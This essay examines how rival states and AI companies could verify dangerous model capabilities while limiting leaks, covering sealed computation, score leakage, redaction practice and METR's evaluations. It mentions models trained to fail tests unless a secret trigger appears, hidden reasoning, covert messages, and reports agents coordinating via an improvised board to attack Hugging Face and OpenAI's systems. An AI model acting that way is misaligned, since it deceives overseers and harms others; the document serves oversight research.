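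No nuclear treaty in force appears to rely on any of this equipment. Treaties between the United States and Russia counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carried them (Yan and Glaser, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2015). *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that the fear of leaks had prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), no nuclear arms control agreement has been in force anywhere since New START expired. The chemical inspectors' rules contain a simpler version of the idea in yes-or-no sample tests, which depend on agreed procedures rather than on a machine that both sides have to trust.

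### Sealed computers

For an AI model, the sealed cabinet would have to be a computer. The nearest commercial equivalent is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides the data inside it and can prove which program it ran. A would load its model and B's test program into this protected part. The processor would compute a fingerprint of the program and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. B's experts could check the signature against the manufacturer's records, compare the fingerprint with that of the agreed program, and accept the answer without seeing the weights or the transcripts.

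This works if both governments trust the manufacturer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that rival states would, because they are unlikely to believe that a commercial supplier could resist pressure from foreign governments or its own. The chip would also be in A's building, and Cankaya expects that no seal will fully protect hardware from a highly capable state in the near future. He points out that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Running an AI model takes some of the most complicated chips in the world.

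The fingerprint itself, called a hash, is easier to trust because anyone can compute it on their own machine. A hash has the same short length whatever the size of the file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash completely. If A hands over a hash now and the file later, B can confirm that nobody altered the file in between, so the hash serves as a commitment. A could commit to its weights file this way before the visit without revealing any weights. A short message such as a score needs more care. Ten attempts have only eleven possible scores, so B could hash each one and see which matched. Adding a long random string to the message before hashing it prevents this.

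A working draft by Cankaya, which cites research from June 2026, combines hashes with a sealed room to check what a data centre computes, for instance whether it runs only approved models. Applied to the invented example, the method would work as follows.

Devices on the data centre's network cables compute hashes of the passing traffic and send only the hashes to B. A keeps the traffic and recomputes the hashes to make sure that the devices send nothing else. Later, B picks some hashes at random and asks to check the records behind them. A brings those records into an air-gapped room in its data centre, with no ordinary network connection to the outside. At least three computers in the room examine the same records, including one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one supplied by a third party. Each checks that the records match the hashes, repeats the computation and decides whether the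 computation obeyed the rules. A message leaves the room only if the computers agree, and only in a format that the two governments settled beforehand. When nothing is wrong, the message might contain just the hashes that the computers checked.

The host checks this message on its way out. A glass splitter in the cable sends an identical copy to A, which compares it with its own computer's answer. A's equipment also converts the light into an electrical signal and back, so that B's machine can't hide extra information in the flicker of its laser. B gets a copy of the converted signal to make sure A didn't alter it.

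This is a much narrower power than the right to review a draft. A can object that the message is not what the computers should have produced, but not that the answer is embarrassing. A could still stop the message by making its own computer disagree with the others, but B would notice that nothing had arrived, and under Cankaya's rules the disagreement would start an investigation. He leaves open what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. Disagreements are also a risk to A, since a malicious computer on B's side could send a little information with each deliberate failure. The two sides would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

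Many of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies copy network traffic in a similar way, and the splitters are ordinary optical components. Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya has done it for a model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Nobody appears to have put the whole system together. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for others to criticise, and his list of unsolved problems includes how to install the computers securely and how to supply them with power. The room also has almost no margin for error, because B's machine inside it works directly on A's weights. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, whereas Harack and colleagues estimated that verifying rules about data centres would take about five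 years of serious work.

Software could eventually replace the room. With a digital zero-knowledge proof, A could show that a particular model produced a particular output without giving B's machine access to the weights. Cankaya cites one system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. That might be fast enough for occasional spot checks, but each attempt in B's network break-in test could involve thousands of such passes.

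### Three successes behind a green light

Cankaya's room checks whether a computation followed a rule, but in principle it could also run B's test. Suppose A and B used such a room, with a lamp that turned green if the model succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts. Three successes in ten attempts would turn the lamp green, and B's ministers would read that the model is under the limit.

The evidence behind the green light is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 7 per cent to 65 per cent. A model that succeeds 65 per cent of the time would score three or fewer about one time in forty, and a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time would score three or more about as often. The result is therefore compatible with a model that hardly ever gets in, and also with one that gets in nearly two times out of three, which is well over the limit.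 The light would also be green for a score of 0, where the upper end of the interval is about 31 per cent.

Warhead inspectors face the same problem. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues consider it essential for everyone to agree on acceptable error rates. They note that the host mainly worries about a machine that rejects genuine objects, while the inspectors worry about one that accepts dummies. To agree on error rates, A and B have to agree on the number of attempts and the rule for the lamp. The table gives the chance of a green light under three rules for models with different true success rates.

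| True success rate | Green if fewer than 5 of 10 succeed | Green if at most 1 of 10 succeeds | Green if fewer than 50 of 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 15% | over 99% |
| 40% | 63% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 38% | 1% | 46% |
| 60% | 17% | under 1% | 2% |

Under the first rule, a model that is clearly over the limit gets a green light about one time in six. The second rule almost never passes such a model, but it gives a red light to a model at 30 per cent most of the time, so A would never accept it. A hundred attempts is much fairer to both sides, though a model right at the limit still has a roughly even chance of either result. That could be tolerable if the lamp had a third colour for results too close to call. Cankaya describes a protocol, *Agentic Witnessing*, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer "unsure".

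Extra attempts don't help if something was wrong with the test. If the practice network crashed in four of the seven failures, the true score is 3 out of 6, exactly half, and the light should have been red. A person reading the transcripts would notice the crashes, but a program that counts successes would miss them unless someone had written a rule about crashes. The light would not reveal the badly closed connection in A's test environment at all, because it only gives a result about the model.

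### Why a capability is harder to measure than plutonium

Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the mass of a piece of plutonium, that trained experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where there is no equivalent method for detecting harm from a system before it happens.

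One reason is that the score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out what the model can do. This work is called elicitation, and it includes giving the model better instructions, useful tools, more time, or extra training on similar tasks. Suppose A's model succeeds 3 times in 10 when B's experts give it only a command line. The same model might succeed 7 times in 10 if someone spent a month building a program that scans the network and keeps notes for it. A green light means only that the model stayed under the limit with the effort B's experts could manage in five days. A's engineers probably know how to get more out of it, but they have little reason to help. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require states to commit, by hash, to the software they use around their models. This would let B confirm which setup A had used in a test, but not whether a better one existed.

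Even the limit is somewhat arbitrary. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts has about an 83 per cent chance of getting in at least once in five tries, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. An attacker would be satisfied with that, although the model is officially under the limit.

The choice of tasks matters as much as effort. A's staff built the practice network, and a model that fails there might do well on a network that looks more like a hospital's. A warhead barrier can rely on a few properties because physicists know which ones a warhead must have. Nobody has a comparable list of properties for a model that can break into networks. If the two governments fix the tasks months in advance, A can also train its model to fail them. B could bring its own tasks and reveal them only inside the sealed room, but in Cankaya's design A sees everything that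 enters, so each task would be secret only until its first use and B would need new ones for every visit.

B also has to know that it tested the right model. Warhead inspectors have a similar problem, since their template is useless if the reference warhead is a dummy. Kowitt and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, because a country is unlikely to put dummies on its missiles. An unreleased AI model has no deployed copies to choose from. A hash would prove that the tested file was the one A had committed to, but A could have committed to an older and weaker version. If A's data centre had recorded hashes of its work for months, B could at least check that the tested model was one that A's engineers had been using.

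A could also hand over the right model after changing its behavior, for example by training it to fail at breaking into networks unless its instructions contained a secret phrase. This would be like Tolk's hidden switch, but in the model being tested instead of the measuring equipment. Cankaya lists finding such triggers as an open research problem, and experts who see only a green light have nothing to examine for them.

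## What a cleared result can still reveal

A result that A's reviewer has cleared can still let a reader infer something A meant to keep secret, which specialists call leakage. A and B might settle for a green or red light because it reveals so little, and they can calculate how little. Because of leakage, they would need to do the same calculation for every score and average that leaves the site.

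### Counting in bits

The usual unit of information is the bit, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result with N possible values reveals at most log₂ N bits on average, where log₂ N is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach N. A pass/fail light has two values, so it reveals at most one bit. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 has eleven values and reveals at most about 3.5 bits, and one from 0 to 100 reveals at most about 6.7.

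*Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) defines leakage as the average reduction in uncertainty. Another measure is how much easier it becomes to guess the secret in one try. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) gives formulas for both and includes a small program whose secret has four equally likely values. By the first measure, the program leaks about 0.81 bits, the same as a yes-or-no answer that singles out one of the four values. That answer also raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in two. In general, a result with N possible values can multiply that chance by at most N, so one bit can at most double it.

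The limit applies to the average amount leaked, so a rare answer can reveal much more. Suppose B may ask whether the model scored exactly 62 out of 100. If every score is equally likely, the answer will nearly always be no, and the question leaks only 0.08 bits on average. But if the answer is yes, B learns the exact score. A should therefore check how much the most revealing answer to each question would leak, as well as the average.

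The number of bits in a result also doesn't measure its importance. The answer to "can the model shut down a power station?" is one bit, while the site canteen's weekly menu would be thousands.

### Seven answers make a score

Suppose A won't disclose a score out of 100 but will confirm whether it reaches any threshold B names. The true score is 62. B starts in the middle and chooses each new threshold based on the last answer.

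| B's question | A's answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50? | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| At least 75? | No | 50 to 74 |
| At least 62? | Yes | 62 to 74 |
| At least 68? | No | 62 to 67 |
| At least 65? | No | 62 to 64 |
| At least 63? | No | 62 |

B needed six answers here and would never need more than seven, because each answer roughly halves the list and seven halvings are enough to single out one value from up to 128. A's reviewer would have cleared every answer as a single harmless bit.

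The remedy is to fix the thresholds before the test and count them. Seven thresholds chosen in advance divide the scores into eight ranges, so they reveal at most three bits, and B would need a hundred to be sure of finding the exact score. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* gives a general version of this result, in which a fixed list of questions can reveal as much as questions chosen one at a time, but may have to be longer by a factor of up to the number of different questions available.

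Fixing the questions in advance isn't enough if B can choose any questions it likes. B could still recover the score with seven questions by asking whether it is odd and then asking for each of its other binary digits. Whether a score is odd has nothing to do with danger, so the agreement should let B ask only whether the score reaches a threshold.

A also has to count how many times the test runs. A model with a low success rate gets a green light more often than one near the limit, so if B could run the ten-attempt test twenty times, it could estimate the true rate fairly well from the number of green lights.

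### Subtracting one average from another

Two cleared averages can together reveal the result of a single task. Suppose B's experts also run 50 short tasks, one of which is an attack on the software that controls water pumps. The model solves 31 of them, and A clears the average, 62.0 per cent. The experts then decide that the water-pump task was badly written and ask for the average without it, which A also clears, at 63.3 per cent. Since 63.3 per cent is 31 out of 49, the model must have failed the water-pump task.

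If the model had solved the water-pump task, it would have solved 30 of the other 49, which is 61.2 per cent. Since 63.3 per cent is 31 out of 49, the model must have failed it. Working out a single result by comparing two averages, neither of which reveals it alone, is called differencing. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) gives the example of a village of 16 people with mean earnings of £49,125. A researcher leaves out the highest earner as unusual and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15, so anyone with both means can work out that the highest earner made £300,000.

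Rounding hides the result on a single task only if the test is large. With 50 tasks, the averages with and without one task round to 62 and 63 per cent, which still reveals whether the model solved that task. With 620 successes in 1,000 tasks, the average without one task rounds to 62 per cent whether the model solved that task or not.

An average score of 0 or 100 per cent does not hide the results of individual tasks. If the model fails all 50 tasks, B can infer from the score of 0 per cent that it failed each one.

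A can make a similar mistake when it deletes a number. Suppose the report divides the 31 successes into five kinds of task, with 12, 9, 6, 3 and 1 successes, and A deletes the 12 but leaves the total. A reader can recover the 12 by subtracting the other four numbers from 31. To prevent this, A has to delete either the total or a second number, even if nobody considers the second number sensitive. Ritchie doesn't recommend deleting a second number for research, partly because researchers resent losing harmless results.

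### What statistical data centres do

Statistics offices and health services have handled these problems for years, because they let researchers analyse confidential records in secure environments and check the results before they leave. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), now in its second edition, is the standard European reference. The secret in these environments is usually a fact about one person or company, while in an AI test it would be the result of one task. The same defences partly carry over.

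The simplest defence is a minimum count. Griffiths, Greci and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* with two companies whose combined turnover is £1,000,000. If one knows its own share is £400,000, it can subtract to find its rival's. It can't do this when the total includes a third company, so three is the smallest safe number. Data owners set minimums from 3 to 30, and ten is common because it leaves a margin against differencing. Ritchie (2022) still calls the choice of a threshold "an unsolved problem" in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*. A minimum of ten tasks would not have stopped the water-pump subtraction, because both averages covered about fifty tasks. It would also prevent B from learning the average for a group of eight tasks, even if those were the eight it cared about most.

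Dominance rules deal with totals that come mostly from one large contributor. Suppose four companies have turnovers of 800, 150, 30 and 20 million pounds. The second company can subtract its own 150 from the total of 1,000 and conclude that the largest has at most 850, which is about 6 per cent too high. Under the p% rule, the total is safe only if the contributors below the top two add up to at least p per cent of the largest. Here they add up to 50, or 6.25 per cent of 800, so a data centre that set p at 10 would block the total. The European Central Bank (ECB) asks instead that the largest observation be no more than 85 per cent of the total, so this table would pass. An AI test has the same weakness if some tasks earn more points than others. If one task is worth 40 points out of 100, any score above 60 shows that the model solved it.

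Most data centres also have people check the results. According to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*, two independent checkers manually review every output from the secure research service of the UK's Office for National Statistics. The best figures on how long checking takes come from OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for research on health records. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022 and answered 91 per cent of them within seven days. Of the 75 requests that reviewers timed, about 55 per cent took less than ten minutes and about 95 per cent less than half an hour, although the few that took 30 to 40 minutes accounted for just over 30 per cent of the reviewers' time.

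At that speed A could easily clear a page of scores within the 48 hours that the Test-Ban Treaty allows a host. Transcripts would take much longer. Ritchie's guide cites an estimate that 90 per cent of requests to data centres are routine and only 1 per cent are new in kind, whereas almost everything in the first few AI visits would be new. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) write in *Setting up output checking processes* that data services have few guidelines for findings in words.

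Software can do some of the checking. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO, which checks each table against minimum counts and dominance rules as the researcher produces it. In the final project report, *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, one Scottish data centre reported that it had tried the toolkit on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. But the version Preen and colleagues describe examines each result by itself, so it doesn't look for differencing between tables.

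Differencing is hard to check for. Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020), in *Understanding output checking*, call it unsolvable in theory, since a reader can combine a result with any past or future one. Even if a checker considers only past results, 1,000 of them require 1,000 comparisons for each new result, or about half a million if the new result might be combined with any two of the old ones. Data centres therefore check only a reasonable selection, such as recent results by the same researcher. A and B would have far fewer results to compare and could keep a joint register of everything A has cleared. The register should also include scores that A's company has published, since B can subtract those too.

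Some systems also limit the questions. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes a network of hospitals that lets researchers count matching patients without seeing their records. Researchers have to wait a set time between queries. The network treats any count below a minimum (100 by default) as zero, rounds the total, and keeps a log at each hospital. Waiting slows a threshold search but doesn't stop it. If B's experts could ask one question a day, they could narrow a score out of 100 to at most four possibilities in five days and find the exact score on their next visit.

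The last common defence is noise, a small random change to each result. If the machine adds a random whole number between −3 and +3 to the number of tasks solved, B can no longer tell whether one missing task changed the result. But if B can ask again and get fresh noise each time, the average of a hundred answers will be off by only about a fifth of a task. Statisticians prevent this by making the noise depend on the records, so that the same question always gets the same answer. A stricter method, differential privacy, adds enough noise to guarantee mathematically that one person's data can hardly affect the result. Ritchie warns that the guarantee covers a single query and that several queries together can still disclose something.

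Noise does more harm in an AI test than in a census, because the result may decide whether a model is over an agreed limit. Suppose a model counts as over the limit if it solves at least 25 of 50 tasks, and the tested model solves 24. Three of the seven possible noise values (+1, +2 and +3) would put it over the limit. A would also have to prove that the noise was random, since a host that chose the noise could move any borderline model below the limit.

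A nervous host can always think of another way a result might leak information. Ritchie calls this the "what if..?" approach and points out that nobody can refute every possibility. He recommends that checkers assume a result is safe and object only if they can describe a plausible chain of events leading to a breach. B would do well to ask for the same rule. A's reviewer could then object to the second average by doing the subtraction in front of B's experts, but could not object to a single score because it might conceivably help somebody.

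### A report and a terabyte

Written findings hold far more bits than scores, but still only a tiny fraction of what a model holds. A 300-kilobyte report, roughly 50,000 words of plain text, contains about 2.4 million bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits. Even if B's experts filled their reports with nothing but weights, they would need more than three million reports of this size to copy the whole model.

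A's review of the report therefore does not protect the weights. The 8 trillion bits are one terabyte, which fits on a memory card smaller than a thumbnail, so A has to protect the weights by other means, such as searching bags, sealing the ports on its computers and limiting what leaves the site's network. A would need these measures even if B's experts wrote nothing.

Review protects short secrets because a reader who knows what is secret can spot them, which software that counts bits can't do. The sentence "The model uses about 400 billion weights for each token" is under 60 characters, or under 500 bits, but would be useful to a rival laboratory. The description of the badly closed connection is only slightly longer.

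The wording and layout of a report can also carry information that an ordinary reader would not notice. The hidden part would have to be short, but so are the secrets that review is meant to protect. Data centres largely ignore this danger. Ritchie writes that output checking "does not consider 'bad hat' actors", because other safeguards should keep them out. Green, Kendal and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that researchers are not hiding information in their files. Data centres can vet their researchers and refuse access to those who break the rules, but A can't vet B's experts in the same way, and some of them may work for B's weapons laboratories.

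If A is worried about this, it can ask the experts to report on a standard form with fixed choices and little free text. That leaves less room for a hidden message, but also less room to explain why seven attempts failed. A could instead rewrite the free text, but the experts would then be signing a report partly written by A.

The experts may also want to take home tools they built during the visit. A program they wrote by hand is easy enough to read, but a small AI model trained on the transcripts could have memorised parts of them. Data centres have met this problem with models trained on patients' records. Green, Kendal and colleagues report that specialists agree that some models are definitely safe and others definitely unsafe, but that there is "a very large area" in between. Until specialists agree on more of those cases, it would be sensible for A to keep any trained model on the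 site.

### What the experts remember

A secret short enough to write in one sentence is usually short enough to memorise. A ten-digit telephone number is about 33 bits, and most people can learn one quickly. B's four experts could each memorise a few numbers and the name of the badly closed connection, and nobody at the gate would know. Of the three gates, only access gives A any control over this, because experts cannot memorise what A never let them see.

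When the four experts get home, their government can debrief them, questioning them carefully about everything they saw. Good questioners draw out details that the experts would not think to write down. One expert recalls how long the model paused before each command, another recalls a joke that an engineer made about the training data, and a specialist who has never been to A's site sees how the two fit together. Debriefing also undoes much of the protection that averages give. If the experts watched the model fail the water-pump task, their government can learn of the failure by asking them, even if the cleared result gives only an average of 62.0 per cent.

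An agreement can forbid such questions, but A cannot check whether B obeys, and B cannot prove it even if it does. Forbidding the experts to use what they know is even less realistic. An expert who builds models for B's government may find it hard to forget a training trick that obviously works.

Review still gives A control over what B can document, but much less over what B knows. People remember long, exact material poorly, so the experts could not reconstruct ten transcripts, and the four of them may remember the same event differently. Other governments can also examine a signed report with A's comments attached, whereas B's ministers can't show an ally what the experts remember.

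### What the host learns from the draft

The draft report also gives A information about B. A can already watch the tests on its own machines, but the draft shows which of the seven failures B's experts considered near misses, which commands impressed them, and which tasks they thought proved nothing. From that, A can work out how good the experts are and which kinds of attack worry B most. If two pages of the draft are about one hospital program, A may reasonably suspect that B's hospitals use it and that it has a weakness.

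A also reads the draft before B's ministers do, which gives it time to prepare a reply, or to repair the badly closed connection and call the finding out of date. Its engineers could use the experts' comments to make the next model look safer when it is tested. Appointing a security officer as the reviewer helps a little, but B can't check whom that officer talks to. The experts can reduce these risks by leaving out anything that doesn't support their conclusions, such as the full text of their tasks and their opinions about other models.

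A's objections also reveal information. The experts' guess about the design was only rough, but if A clears everything else and insists on deleting the sentence containing it, they learn that they were probably close, and they will remember the number. A can avoid confirming the guess only by announcing before the visit that it will delete every statement about the model's design, right or wrong, and then doing so.

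## How AI companies redact evaluators' written findings

A and B are imaginary, but AI companies and their outside testers have negotiated over real drafts for several years. Most of the published terms come from work by one evaluator, METR, a California non-profit that studies how capable and dangerous advanced AI systems are. METR has evaluated models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies since 2023. It accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access to their models and free credits to run them.

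The host in these cases is a company, and METR writes for the public rather than for one government. A single review therefore covers both reporting and publication, because officials read the same text as everyone else. A company also worries more about competitors than about foreign armies, so it tends to cite intellectual property as the reason for a deletion.

Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot control who tests the model. In 2025 METR evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download, and it lists those evaluations under "No company involvement". But companies do not publish the weights of their most capable models, or the records of what those models did during training and testing, so METR has to accept terms to see either.

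### Approval of the whole text

The simplest term lets the company read and approve everything METR wants to publish before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions that earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. This protects the company well, because a reviewer who sees the complete text can notice when two harmless sentences together reveal a secret. But approving the whole text also means approving its conclusions, even if neither side intended that.

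METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) went through a milder version of this process. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the company's confidential evidence and wrote its own assessment. The two had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review.

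METR considered this a reasonable condition, given how sensitive the evidence was. The two sides informally understood that Anthropic would look for leaks and would not rule on METR's conclusions about safety. METR says the process did not change its conclusions or tone. If Anthropic had objected to a conclusion, though, METR would have had no written rule to point to, whereas chemical weapons inspectors can show a host the treaty. Readers also depend on METR's word that its conclusions and tone did not change. An author who knows the company will read the draft may soften a sentence before anyone asks.

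### Judging the company's own redactions

In the same engagement, METR also reviewed the redactions Anthropic made to its own main report. Anthropic decided what to delete from the public version, and METR read both versions and told the public whether the deletions were fair. The work began in August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft with the proposed redactions and their replacement wording. METR could comment publicly on the redactions as long as it did not reveal what they hid.

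Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four points:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency;
- whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fitted one of those reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each deletion where it occurred, so readers can treat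 the unmarked passages as complete.

The fourth point led to a change. Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 differed little from Opus 4. METR thought this evidence important and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final version states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would produce the same performance if training methods had not changed. The estimate itself stayed secret. METR agreed with that and said that no other redacted material mattered to its assessment.

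A reader therefore knows what kind of evidence is missing, who has seen it and that it helped persuade them. However, METR could not directly verify the estimate. An evaluator can confirm that a redacted passage exists and bears on the argument, but a number in that passage could still be wrong.

METR had a partial remedy for this, which it had also used when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which its judgement depended, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. The answers remain private, but METR asked the company to let its employees read them. Employees already know many of the company's secrets, so showing them the answers reveals little, and they are well placed to notice a false one. METR also got permission to interview employees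 who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist exposed at least one mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and examiners read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to stop writing it down, which would make the text less useful as evidence. Anthropic first answered that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's public review could then mention that there had been limited pressure of this kind, without reproducing Anthropic's private answers.

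### Which version should the evaluator judge?

Discussions like this improve a report, but they also remove evidence of what was wrong with it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. METR had also added a few new issues, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than the difference suggests. The published review mentions this in a footnote but does not list all the original issues.

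METR handled the next report differently. In March 2026, it published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received on 11 February and another of a 3 March version (METR, 2026). It recommended that readers use the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Under this practice, a company can still correct its mistakes, but the original criticism is published anyway. In the A and B example, B's experts could report the badly closed connection even if A repaired it before the draft was finished.

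METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence that Anthropic did not have to clear.

In the next review, in May 2026, METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research and development. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Here too, METR published both an original and an updated review. The case is the clearest evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for confidential material and still publish an unfavourable judgement of its argument.

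METR's assessment of the missing material was more limited this time. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR had seen non-public evidence, some of it through other projects with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out. An evaluator can see a redaction and ask about it, but a fact that the company never put in its report leaves no mark. A company that expected criticism of its redactions could therefore leave the material out of its report instead.

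METR has since published separate reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one on 20 October and the other on 5 November. It had used a different format in October 2025, when it reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, a model with public weights, and published its recommendations with an account of how OpenAI had followed them up. Readers can learn from such a list where the company and the evaluator disagreed, even if they never see the experiments.

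### Approval of facts, but not of the report

The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered four companies at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. The process had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI.
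2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report about all four.
5. A week before the planned date, METR sent the companies a draft as a notice, without asking for approval.

METR made minor edits after the fifth step to correct errors or add information, but the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could withhold facts but could not control METR's conclusions. If A and B had worked this way, A could have withheld the score of 3 out of 10, but B's experts could still have written that the evidence did not convince them that the model was under the limit. The separation is imperfect because a conclusion can reveal a withheld fact. If the experts wrote that the model was "well under the limit", a reader could guess the score fairly closely.

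Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the project for any reason without METR telling the public. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading their private reports, the public would have seen the same four names and the same redaction statement. Nobody outside the project can tell whether anything like this happened, so the four companies may not be typical. The option also helps a company that stays, because METR has a reason to avoid a dispute over a paragraph if the company can leave without explanation.

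METR is unusually frank about the other compromises it made. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It mentioned a redaction in the text only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were therefore redacted without any note. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

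Some of these choices do readers little harm. A careful author would leave out a claim that is both hard to defend and beside the point, whoever the host was. The lack of comparisons matters more, because an official with a small staff may want to know which of the four companies to visit first. The effect of the high bar is the hardest to assess. METR could have published how many redactions it disputed and how many of those disputes it lost without revealing a secret.

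One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's circumstances support this only in part. It needs the companies' models and records, which donors cannot provide, but not their money. According to its list of posts, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

### Six days at OpenAI

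In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began cooperating over a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders examine what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of an evaluator working on a host's premises under agreed reporting terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records.

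OpenAI largely set the scope. On 28 July, METR had published a proposal on how outsiders should investigate such incidents, including what to ask, what access they might need and how to share their findings. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out three matters from the proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach.

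The company also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access on 26 June to the system where the agents later built their message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts METR read supported the end date. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and the investigators could not look into the part of that activity that continued after 13 July. This is the problem A and B have with the badly closed connection. A host that sets the scope this way doesn't need to redact its weak spots, because the evaluators never write about them.

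Within the scope, OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and attested that it had not redacted them, and METR saw no sign that it had. Most still appeared to be missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some seemed to end early. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

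The drafts went back and forth for most of August. The investigators wrote part of the first one on OpenAI's premises, and the company sent it to their outside accounts the next morning, along with other material they had collected.

| August 2026 | What METR did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Submitted a first report, then a heavily revised one | Gave a first round of feedback |
| 3 | Proposed a broader set of data, or publication with a note on the gaps | Chose the second option to save time, and invited METR back |
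| 5–6 | Second visit | Answered questions about how it had chosen the data |
| 7–12 | Submitted an expanded report | Returned feedback and redactions after five days |
| 13–14 | Submitted revisions and a new request for data | Agreed to provide most of it |
| 15–16 | Third visit | Supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had |
| 19–20 | Submitted a rewritten report | Returned feedback and redactions after a day |
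| 21–24 | Submitted another version | Returned redactions and final edits after three days |
| 26 | Published | Published its own report |

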